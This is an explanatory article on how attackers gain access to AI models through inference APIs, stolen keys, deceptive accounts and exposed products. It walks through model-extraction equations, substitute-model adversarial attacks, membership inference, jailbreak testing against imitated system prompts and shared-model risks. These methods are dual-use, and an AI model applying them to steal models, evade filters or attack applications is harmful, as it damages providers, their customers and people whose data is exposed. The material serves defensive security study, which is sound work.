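# Gaining access to AI models as an attack tactic: stolen, deceptive and hostile use of inference APIs

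## What model access means and how attackers obtain it

In computer security, access to an AI model means the ability to give the model inputs and observe its outputs, or to inspect the model itself. A model is in practice a set of files that contain its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its architecture, which describes how to combine them. Some developers publish these files as open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and sell the outputs. Their customers send text over the internet and get text back.

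Anyone who wants to copy such a model, look for its weak points or put it to a forbidden use must therefore find a way to query it. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists this step separately as "AI Model Access". One way in is the interface that paying customers use, so it helps to follow an ordinary request through it first.

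### One request through an inference API

An inference API is an interface through which a program sends inputs to a hosted model and receives its outputs. "Inference" means running a model that has already been trained. OpenAI's documentation page *Create chat completion* gives an example in which a program sends an API key, the name of a model (GPT-6.2 Astra), and a message asking the model to say hello in one sentence. The API returns a greeting, a marker that the answer ended normally, and a count of 19 input tokens and 10 output tokens. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write, and providers charge by the token.

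The API key is a secret string that tells the provider which account to bill and hold responsible. OpenAI's *API Overview* classes it as a "bearer" credential, which works much like a banknote: whoever holds it can use it, and nothing in the string shows who that is. The usage counts towards the organisation and project behind the key. If the owner notices a leak and revokes the key, the revocation takes effect within a few seconds. (The noticing can take a good deal longer.)

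A request often contains more than the user's message. A company that builds an application on somebody else's model usually writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions (such as to answer only questions about the company's products) sent with whatever the user types. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the system prompt its own field in the request. The interface is stateless, according to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, so the caller also sends the whole conversation again with every turn. The caller can invent that history, including replies Claude never gave. A program with a key therefore controls nearly everything the model reads, while a person typing into a finished application controls only part of it.

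The model then generates its answer one token at a time. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the logarithm of its probability is

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A token with a 50% chance has a log-probability of about −0.69, and one with a 1% chance about −4.61. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus a term that is the same for every token at that position, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. Most callers never look at these values, but they can request them. OpenAI's interface can return the log-probability of each token in the answer and of up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position, though support varies by model. A ten-token greeting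 can therefore come with up to 200 scored candidates, while the plain reply has no scores. The scores are much more useful than the plain reply to an attacker trying to work out what is inside the model.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This is called hidden reasoning when the provider withholds it or shows only a summary. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens separately from the visible output, so a caller can learn how long the reasoning was without reading it. Anyone training a copy of the model would want the full text because it contains the steps as well as the result.

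Each party to a request sees different information. The user of an application sees a question and an answer. The application's developer, who holds the key, also sees the system prompt, any log-probabilities and the bill. The provider sees all the text that arrived, the account behind the key and the volume of use. Only the provider has the weights, the full set of logits and the hidden reasoning. OpenAI gives every request an identifier and returns it with the organisation's name and the amount left under its rate limits, which cap requests and tokens over a period.

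Providers often don't know who is using an application built on their API, even when they know a lot about the developer's account. OpenAI lets developers attach a stable label for each of their users to help it detect abuse, and recommends hashing the username or email address first, which turns it into a string that does not reveal the original. Anthropic has a similar optional field and asks developers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. These practices protect users' privacy, but they can leave the provider with very little information about who the users are.

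### The ATLAS tactic and its four techniques

ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, which MITRE calls a tactic, and by the method, which it calls a technique. The scheme comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of break-ins to ordinary computer systems, and 14 of the 16 tactics in ATLAS refer to a counterpart there. The two without one are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing and testing an attack on a model. MITRE created both entries on 13 May 2021. The details of ATLAS change, and have changed more often since MITRE moved to the monthly updates announced in its *Secure AI v2 release* (2026). In the July 2026 version, AI Model Access contains four techniques.

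The most direct form of model access is through an inference API. In one exercise, Microsoft's Azure red team, which attacks systems to test them, targeted a new Microsoft product by querying the publicly available version of its image model. An automated system kept altering a picture and checking the response until the model misclassified the picture, although the changes were too slight for a person to notice.

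An attacker can also reach a model through a product that contains it, without dealing with whoever runs the model. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security discovered that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a copy of the filter on them. From the copy they learned which words made a message look safe, and emails they wrote using those words got past the real filter.

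Full access means having a model's architecture and weights. Trend Micro's researchers searched the internet for container registries, which store packaged software, and found more than 8,000 private ones that their owners had exposed by mistake. The registries held 1,453 different AI models, for tasks such as recognising faces and identity documents, and anyone could have downloaded them without a password.

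Physical access differs from the other kinds because the attacker need not touch any software. If a model processes camera images, anyone who can put something in front of the camera can choose part of its input. MITRE's red team used a printed pattern to do this to a commercial face identification service.

Security researchers call full access to a model "white-box" access. With "black-box" access, an attacker can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights. Black-box attacks generally work less well and take more queries, as MITRE notes, and the provider may be watching. An attacker who has the weights can experiment unobserved on a private machine. Attackers can also have partial access. Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors, which kept its model in the cloud but ran some of its software on the user's computer. They took the local software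 apart and learned which features of a file the model received, which was enough to get most of their altered malware past the detector. An API that returns log-probabilities also reveals more than one that returns only the answer, but less than the weights would.

MITRE grades the maturity of each technique. It rates API access and access through products as "realized", and physical and full access as "demonstrated", a lower grade. It also classes all four examples above as exercises by researchers. They show that each route works but are poor evidence of how often criminals use it.

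### Where access sits in an attack

In the ATLAS matrix, AI Model Access comes fourth, after reconnaissance, resource gathering and initial entry to the system. The order is only a rough guide, as the face identification exercise shows. MITRE's team first researched the target. It then used a valid account to get into the service and its API, and queried the API to find out which people the model could recognise. Next, it collected openly available data, trained a stand-in model, and used its complete knowledge of the stand-in to work out a visual pattern that would mislead it. The team printed the pattern and placed it in the physical environment of the real system, which made the planned misidentification. Two of the ten steps, the API access near the beginning and the printed pattern near the end, fall under AI Model Access.

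In most attacks that involve model access, the access is a means to another goal. Attackers use queries to gather information, such as the categories a model can output or the family of models it belongs to, and to test their attacks. Checking a finished attack may take very few queries, which makes the testing hard to detect. MITRE points out that a single check can be enough for an attack on many devices running copies of the same model. Much the same is true of applications that share a foundation model, a large general model on which many developers build.

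The interface is also the channel for the harmful input itself, for instance a doctored file that a malware detector then lets through. And it can carry things out. An attacker may be able to infer private details of the training data from a model's answers, or collect enough answers to recover its parameters or train a working copy, which is model extraction. (Researchers had done this to commercial prediction services by 2016.)

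Sometimes, however, the attacker's goal is the access itself. In LLMjacking, attackers use or resell someone else's paid access to a language model, usually with stolen credentials. MITRE's case study of LLMjacking has seven steps, none of which falls under AI Model Access. MITRE lists the use of the stolen credentials as "Valid Accounts", under the tactic of gaining higher permissions. A defender who read only the entry on model access would miss one of the simplest ways to get it.

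### Three kinds of improper use

MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* defines the API technique as gaining access to a model "via legitimate access to the inference API". "Legitimate" is accurate in many cases, where the attacker opens an account, pays, and sends requests that look like anyone else's. But MITRE also files under this technique a red team that used "an exposed API" and academics who "abused a public facing application" to collect translations. The technique describes only how the attacker reached the model. Whether the attacker had any right to that access is a separate question with at least three different answers.

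Stolen access is the use of another person's credentials. MathGPT was a public website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to solve maths problems, and someone exploited a flaw in it and obtained the site's API key. MITRE notes that the intruder could have used the key to exhaust the site's query budget and add to its costs. Because the account was genuine, the provider's records would have shown the intruder's queries as the victim's. The account holder has good reason to help once the bill arrives, and revoking the key stops further use of it.

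In deceptive access, the attacker uses an account obtained by lying, perhaps about a name, a country or a line of business, or about whether fifty accounts belong to one customer. One security researcher registered accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in the names of real companies. Employees thought the accounts were official, joined them and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and alter. With an inference API, the attacker usually deceives the provider. Because the account is the attacker's own, no innocent customer will see a strange bill and complain, and closing one account does little to stop the attacker from opening another.

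In the remaining case, the customer gives a true name and pays the bill, but breaks the provider's terms or the law by what they ask for or what they do with the answers. A stolen key or a false name leaves investigators evidence outside the conversation. Here the provider has little to go on except the requests and responses, and even those can be ambiguous, as two common examples show.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a standard method, often used with the model owner's permission. OpenAI's API, for example, has a setting that stores outputs for use in the company's own distillation product. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone does it to another company's model without permission, though a single query may look the same in both cases.

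A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Criminals use jailbreaks, and so do safety researchers who want to find the faults first. An attacker with an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. MITRE notes that "uncensored" versions are already in circulation.

A single operation can combine several means of access and kinds of user. One example is a relay, a service that resells access to models and hides the real user from the provider. It may run on stolen keys or on accounts its operators opened under false names, and some of its customers may only want a cheaper chatbot.

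## 2016 to 2020: Prediction services reveal the models behind them

In the mid-2010s Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, sold machine learning as an online service. A customer uploaded a table of data, the service trained a model on it, and programs could then send the model new cases and receive predictions. Amazon and Google kept the trained model on their own servers and did not give a copy even to the customer who had supplied the data. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for predictions, which makes little sense if those people can obtain the model itself.

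In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) worked out models from every prediction service they investigated, using only the answers to ordinary requests sent through the ordinary interface. The services had relied on the belief that a model stays secret as long as its file stays on the server.

The services' answers gave attackers a lot of information. A prediction service could return only a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", but most also returned a confidence score, the probability the model assigns to the label. BigML gave its scores to five decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits, far more precision than sorting email requires.

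### Solving for the parameters

The easiest model to steal was a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions that all the services offered. It describes each case by $d$ numbers, called features (a person's age and working hours, for instance). It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

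$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b)}}$$

Anyone who has the probability can undo the conversion. The logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, is the original total:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The attacker chose the features and received $p$, so the only unknowns are the $d$ weights and the constant. Each query supplies one linear equation, so $d+1$ queries are enough to find all $d+1$ unknowns, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

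Suppose a hidden model has two features, with $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = 0.5$. The attacker sends the inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the service returns 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. The log-odds of these scores are 0.498, 2.498 and −0.498. Both features are zero in the first query, so its log-odds equal $b$. The second value is $w_1 + b$, which gives $w_1 = 2.000$, and the third is $w_2 + b$, which gives $w_2 = -0.996$. The small errors come from rounding the scores to three decimal places and would practically disappear with 16 digits.

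Tramèr and colleagues did this to logistic regressions trained on a range of public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. On Google's platform, each theft would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data. A customer could therefore have a service train a model on an enormous dataset and copy it by paying for a few dozen predictions. This could undermine a company's plan to recover the cost of training through prediction fees.

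The same idea works for models with more than two possible labels and for small neural networks. The equations are not linear for these models, so the attacker has to search for an approximate solution. For one neural network with 2,225 parameters, the copy matched the original on 98.2% of test cases after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. The calculations took less than four minutes on an ordinary laptop.

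Decision trees needed a different method because they have no smooth formula to solve. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests, such as whether the size is over 40 or the colour is red, until each case reaches an end point called a leaf. Every case in a leaf gets the same label and score, so the score can help identify the leaf. If two inputs get the same label and exactly the same five-decimal score, they probably reached the same leaf.

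The attacker starts with a random input and changes one feature at a time. In the researchers' toy example, the first input is red and has size 50. The attacker repeatedly halves the range of sizes to find that the leaf changes at 40 and 60, then tries other colours and finds that only red inputs reach the original leaf. That leaf therefore covers red inputs with sizes between 40 and 60. The attacker then explores the other leaves, starting from the inputs that reached them.

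BigML made decision trees easier to copy by accepting inputs with missing values. When a test in the tree needed a missing value, the service stopped there and returned the result for that point, so an attacker could map the tree from the top down. For a tree with 318 leaves, trained on tax data, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. It also helped when several leaves returned the same label and score. A tree trained on a survey of how Americans like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. A copy made using only complete inputs matched it on 92% of test cases, while the top-down copy matched on all of them.

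The researchers then attacked the live services:

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

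All four copies matched their originals on every input tested. The attacks spent most of their time waiting for the services to reply, and the two on Amazon cost 7 and 15 cents. Copying the census model took extra work because Amazon sorted numbers into ranges before feeding them to the model and only partially documented this step. The researchers found the edges of the ranges by changing one number at a time and watching for a jump in the output.

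The researchers had trained all the target models in their own accounts, so they took no one else's model, and they told the companies about the problem in February 2016. The experiments are good evidence of what the interfaces allowed, but they don't show that anyone was stealing models in this way.

The method is now largely obsolete because models have grown too large for it. The best ratio the researchers reported was about one query for every ten parameters. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would take 10 billion queries. Sending them one after another at about ten a second, the approximate speed of Amazon's service, would take more than 30 years. Deeper networks also produce equations that are harder to solve. People who target large language models have settled for other goals, such as recovering one part of the model from its scores, as researchers did in 2024, or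 training a copy on its answers.

### Substitute models

An attacker who only wants to fool a model doesn't need such an exact copy. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) wanted to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Finding the right alterations normally takes white-box access, because the attacker has to calculate how a slight change in each part of the input affects the output. The researchers trained a substitute for the hidden model and did the calculations on that.

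Their first target was a neural network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained image classifiers for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later they could query a classifier that was right about 95% of the time. MetaMind didn't reveal the network's design, and the interface returned labels without confidence scores.

Acting as attackers, the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind label them, and trained a small substitute network on the labeled pictures. For each picture, they then calculated which pixel changes would most affect the substitute's output, made a new picture with those changes, and sent it to MetaMind for a label. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 pictures after six rounds. When the researchers used random noise to choose the inputs instead, the substitute failed to learn.

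The finished substitute classified only 67% of digits correctly on a standard test. A second one, which started from 150 pictures from a public collection, reached 81%. Even so, when the researchers altered 10,000 pictures to fool the first substitute, MetaMind's classifier got 79% of them wrong, and with the second it got 84% wrong. Attacks prepared on one model often work on another, a property researchers call transferability. Papernot and colleagues attribute it to the two models drawing the boundaries between digits in similar places.

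The alterations in this test shifted each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), although the researchers report that people could still recognise the digits. Against a similar classifier that they had trained themselves, the success rate of the altered pictures rose from 22% with a shift of 0.25 to 85% with a shift of 0.5.

They then attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After only 800 queries, using simple logistic regressions as substitutes, they got Amazon's model to misclassify 96% of the altered pictures and Google's 89%. Amazon's service returned scores, but the researchers used only the labels. Amazon's figure is probably high partly because its model was also a logistic regression, a type that is particularly easy to fool.

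When the researchers trained a classifier of their own on pictures with large alterations, the attack's success rate fell to about 1% for shifts of 0.3 and 10% for shifts of 0.4. Up to 71% of the attacks still worked after training on smaller alterations.

### Membership inference

Query access can also reveal information about the people whose data went into a model. In membership inference, an attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a neighbour's record was in the training data reveals that the neighbour has the disease.

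Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used the fact that many models behave differently on records from their training data, often giving more confident and more accurate answers. To learn what counts as unusually confident for a particular hidden target model, they trained imitations, which they called shadow models, on the same commercial service. They chose the shadow models' training data, so they knew which records each one had trained on. They queried every shadow model with records from its training data and with new ones, and trained an attack model to tell the two sets of answers apart. Then they applied the attack model to the target's answers.

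One test used shopping records that listed which of 600 products each customer had bought. After training on 10,000 records, the target model sorted customers into 100 shopping styles. The researchers trained 20 shadow models. Of the records that the attack identified as training data, 94% were correct for a model trained by Google and 74% for one trained by Amazon with default settings. Both figures are for the median shopping style. Random guessing would give 50%, because half of the test records came from the training data. The attack also missed hardly any of the training records in the test.

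That even split makes the attack look more reliable than it would be in many real situations. If only one in every hundred records an attacker checks was in the training data, then with the error rates measured on the Google model, only about 13% of the records the attack picked out would be correct.

The attack also needs realistic data to train the shadow models. An attacker who has none can generate it by querying the target with random records, altering them, and keeping the changes that make the target more confident. Shokri and colleagues made 30,000 artificial shopping records this way, using an average of 156 queries each, or almost 4.7 million in total. That is far more than it took to copy any of the models in the extraction experiments. With this data, the attack's precision stayed high, at about 90%, but it now found only about half of the training records.

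The hospital test used records of hospital stays released by the Texas health department. A Google model learned to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. The attack correctly identified training data in 66% of the records it flagged, and that share was above 85% for more than 20 of the procedures.

Other models revealed almost nothing. Precision was 50.3% for a model that predicted income from census records and 51.7% for a digit classifier, barely better than guessing. The main difference is overfitting, meaning that a model does much better on its training data than on new cases. Google's model of the 100 shopping styles was right on 99.9% of the training records but only 66% of new ones, while the census model scored about 84% on both. The number of labels also matters, because a model with 100 labels returns 100 probabilities, while one with two labels effectively returns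 a single number. With only two shopping styles, precision fell to 50.5%. Overfitting isn't the whole explanation, because an Amazon model was more overfitted than Google's but revealed less.

Copying a model first can reduce the number of queries needed for other attacks on its training data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face recognition model by searching for the picture it would most confidently match to each name, a method called model inversion. With black-box access, this took about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in the data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make a close copy of the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer. MITRE's ATLAS now lists model theft and the two privacy attacks under a single entry, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*.

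### Proofpoint, Cylance and the translation services

The experiments described so far used models that researchers had set up as targets. ATLAS also records attacks that researchers carried out in 2019 and 2020 on products that paying customers and the public relied on.

To copy Proofpoint's email filter, as described earlier, the team at Silent Break Security only had to send messages through it and read the scores in their headers. According to MITRE, the filter scored each word in an email on several variables and treated the message as spam if the total was too low. Vulners' *CVE-2019-20634*, the public record of the flaw, covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019 and treats the exposed scores themselves as a security hole.

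Cylance's malware detector ran on the customer's computer, so anyone with the product could study it. Researchers at Skylight, an Australian security firm, read the company's patent filings and public talks and then switched on detailed logging. The logs showed how the detector worked, including how much various attributes of a file raised or lowered its reputation score. The researchers also discovered a second model, which could overrule the main one if it classified a file as good. They took pieces of text from a video game that the detector treated favourably and attached them to known malware, which did not require copying either model.

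SecurityWeek reported that Skylight Cyber claimed success with more than 83% of 384 malicious files, while Cylance prepared an update and played down the problem. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, gave the reported rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%, and said an attacker would need little effort in either case. The update didn't reach everyone quickly. In September 2019, about seven weeks after publishing *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Skylight wrote that the method still worked on the home edition.

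The translation case needed the most ordinary access of the three, because Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran had public websites and APIs. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, read published research to learn what kinds of data and model designs the companies used. They translated large numbers of sentences through the services and trained a model of similar design on the sentence pairs. MITRE describes the copy's quality as close to that of the commercial systems. The group then used the copy to find sentences that would be translated wrongly, and these also caused errors on the real Google and Systran websites, including mistranslations of a chosen word, vulgar language and missing sentences.

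The translation services had exposed only translations. Proofpoint could remove the scores from its headers and Cylance could restrict its logs, but a translation service has to return the text that the copy learns from. In this respect, the Berkeley experiment resembles the later disputes over language models more than the equation-solving of 2016 does.

### Rounded scores and bare labels

Rounding the scores, the obvious remedy for a service that does return them, helps very little in the two-feature example. If the service returned 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker would calculate weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49, close to the true values of 2, −1 and 0.5. With a single decimal place, the estimates become 1.79, −0.81 and 0.41. To improve them, an attacker can send more queries with different inputs, so that the rounding errors partly cancel out.

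Tramèr and colleagues found much the same in their experiments. Rounding confidence scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the theft of models with several labels. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it was still far more accurate than attacks that used labels alone. For most decision trees that predict a label, rounding to three or four places seriously weakened the attack, because more leaves shared the same score and could not be told apart. Attacks on trees that predict a number, such as a price, were unaffected, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

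Removing the scores is a stronger measure. If the two-feature model answers "yes" whenever the probability is above one half, the three original queries return yes, yes and no. Countless combinations of weights fit those answers, but the labels show that the answer changes somewhere between (0,0) and (0,1). The attacker can query the point halfway between them, see which side of the boundary it falls on, and keep halving the gap. Ten steps locate the boundary to within a thousandth. A second search, from (0,0) towards (−1,0), finds another point on the boundary. Because the boundary is a straight line, these two points determine it.

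The whole procedure takes 23 queries, compared with three when using scores. It also recovers slightly less, because the attacker can't tell how confident the original model is. A model with all its parameters doubled would give exactly the same labels. The copy is still just as good for someone who only wants the original's yes-or-no decisions.

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published a search of this kind in 2005, long before the prediction services. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. A newer approach was to train a rough copy, query the points where its predictions were least certain, and train it again. This took fewer queries, reaching 99% agreement after 827 on average. Copying models with several labels took about 26,000 queries, compared with 260 when scores were available.

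For neural networks, extraction from labels alone was less complete. An average of 108,200 queries produced copies that agreed with the originals on about 99% of test cases, and the researchers were unsure whether the theft would still be cheaper than paying for predictions. They didn't try to extract decision trees from labels alone. Returning only labels therefore makes theft more expensive, and for some models this may deter a thief who only wants to save money, but someone trying to get past a fraud detector may still be willing to pay. At the minimum price Google set for customers' models, 50 cents per thousand queries, the 65,000 queries for the model with several labels that was hardest to copy would cost $32.50.

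Coarser outputs also only partly protected against membership inference. Shokri and colleagues tested this on neural networks they had trained themselves. On the shopping data, the attack classified 92% of records correctly with full scores, 89% with scores rounded to one decimal place, and 66% with only labels. On the hospital data, the figures were 83%, 81% and 73%. Labels still help the attacker because the model makes different mistakes on its training data than on new records.

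Changing how the model learns worked better than trimming its answers. A moderate penalty on large parameters during training, which discourages overfitting, cut the attack's accuracy on the shopping data to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy on new customers from 66% to 72%. A heavier penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, with a small loss of model accuracy. The same protection reduced the hospital model's accuracy much more, from 55% to 35%.

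Removing scores also hurts honest customers who need to know how certain a prediction is. It helps the provider mainly by forcing attackers to make more queries for each theft, which gives the provider a better chance of spotting one in progress. However, Papernot and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that attackers could divide the queries among several colluding users.

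## 2020 to 2023: Many applications come to share one model

The prediction services of 2016 trained a separate model for each customer. Someone who had learned to fool one company's spam filter had to start again with another company's fraud detector. Over the next few years, many developers stopped training their own models and built on a few very large ones instead.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) named these large models and described how applications came to share them. From the 1990s, many applications used the same learning methods, such as logistic regression, but experts still had to design the features for complex tasks like answering questions. From about 2010, deep learning let applications share an architecture too, although each still had its own weights. With foundation models, they came to share the weights as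 well. A developer trains one model on very broad data, often by making it predict missing words, and other people adapt it to their own tasks. Google's BERT, released in late 2018, made this normal practice for language. By 2021, almost all the best language systems were adapted from a handful of models, and Google's search engine, with four billion users, relied partly on BERT.

Adapting a model to a task usually meant fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task and produces a new set of weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, often didn't need fine-tuning. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, and could do many tasks passably when given a description of them. A company could now build a product by writing a prompt and paying to use the model through an API, without holding any model files. MathGPT, the website whose API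 key an intruder obtained, was one such product, and its requests went to the same model as those of many unrelated businesses.

Cost keeps the number of advanced models small. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that only developers with large resources can create the most advanced models, and predicts that many AI agents will run on a few similar models. An agent is a system in which a model can take actions, such as sending email or running code.

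Bommasani and colleagues warned that "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models". *Foundation models in brief* (2022) notes, for example, that if a model has memorised somebody's private data, every version adapted from it could leak that data. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) adds that an attacker could tamper with the training data, and that a provider can cut off its customers whenever it chooses.

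### From the API to the application and back

The ATLAS entry on API access covers attackers who look for such flaws on purpose. MITRE writes that many systems rely on the same models through an API, "which means they share the same vulnerabilities". An attacker can use the API to find a jailbreak or a hallucination (a false statement that the model invents) and then target applications that run on the same model.

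A shop whose chat assistant can issue refunds would probably notice if someone sent the assistant hundreds of strange messages. An attacker can instead open an account with the model's provider, write a system prompt that imitates the assistant, and experiment there. The shop then sees only the message that worked. The provider has a record of the experiments, but under a separate account with no obvious connection to the shop. MITRE lists this kind of testing as "Verify Attack" and notes that the attacker can then use the attack later, at a convenient time.

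Attackers can use hallucinations in a similar way. If a model regularly recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker who discovers this could publish a malicious package under that name. Every coding assistant built on the model might then recommend it.

The attacker needs to know which model the application uses. MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* warns that logs or metadata may reveal details of the model, as Proofpoint's email headers did. The application's ordinary answers can also identify the model. *LLMmap* (2024) describes a method that sends an application questions chosen because different models answer them differently. A separate model, trained on such answers, then identifies the application's language model and its version. The version matters because the provider may have fixed the fault in a newer one.

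### One fault and a hundred applications

Suppose that 100 applications each have a 5% chance of containing a fault that an attacker can exploit. If every application has its own model and the faults are independent, the expected number of vulnerable applications is 100 × 0.05 = 5. If all 100 use one model and the fault would be in that model, there is a 5% chance that all of them are vulnerable and a 95% chance that none is. The expected number is again 0.05 × 100 = 5, but the range of outcomes is very different:

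| | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number vulnerable | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| Chance that none is vulnerable | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 are vulnerable | 1.1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are vulnerable | about 1 in 10<sup>130</sup> | 5% |

Sharing models also reduces the attacker's work per vulnerable application. An attacker has to search 20 models on average to find a faulty one in either case, but a faulty shared model exposes 100 applications instead of one. Each vulnerable application therefore takes a hundredth of the effort to find, so a search that would be far too much work for one shop's assistant may be worthwhile.

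The comparison may understate the benefit of sharing, because it assumes that a shared model is as likely to be faulty as a separate one. A large provider can spend more on security than a small company can. If the 100 companies' own models each had a 20% chance of a fault, an average of 20 applications would be vulnerable, four times as many as with the shared model. Sharing could then reduce the average damage and still make a disaster more likely. The severity of the disaster would depend on what the applications do. Bommasani and colleagues were particularly worried about a single model being used in several critical functions, or in the failsafes that protect them, because a backup that uses the same model may fail at the same time.

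### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers often compare this situation to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop because all the plants are alike. Computer security researchers have long used this comparison. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm when nothing goes wrong.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two human evaluators make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

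A small example shows what can happen. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 points to either firm. A human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, the expected value of a firm's hire is:

| | Rival uses human evaluator | Rival uses algorithm |
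|---|---|---|
| Firm uses human evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each gets 61.8 points, less than the 62.1 each would get with human evaluators. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas with independent rankings the second firm often hires the person the first firm missed. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when neither does.

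Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under quite general conditions, two firms can rationally adopt the same algorithm and be jointly worse off, even though it is more accurate than their human evaluators. Such an algorithm exists however accurate the evaluators are.

The theorem has very little bearing on security, because its model has no attacker and no hidden fault, and the harm depends on the two firms competing for the same people. Two shops that rent the same chatbot aren't in that position. But their incentives are similar, since each shop has good reason to choose the best model available and little reason to consider that its choice makes the shared model a more valuable target.

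The loss in the example is also small, about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much a related kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. It leaves several other models of monoculture as open questions. A limit on losses from poor hiring would not limit what an attacker could do with a shared fault.

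### Different models with the same errors

Companies could try to avoid a monoculture by choosing models from different providers. How much this helps depends on how different the models really are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it considered only the questions both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google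 and one from Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

Some of this agreement has an innocent explanation, such as a wrong answer that would tempt anyone, or a mistake in the answer key that causes two good models to be marked wrong for the same correct answer. Still, shared errors have practical effects. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' decisions had been independent. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it tended to accept mistakes that it also made. A company that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

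Newer measurements also show different models making similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

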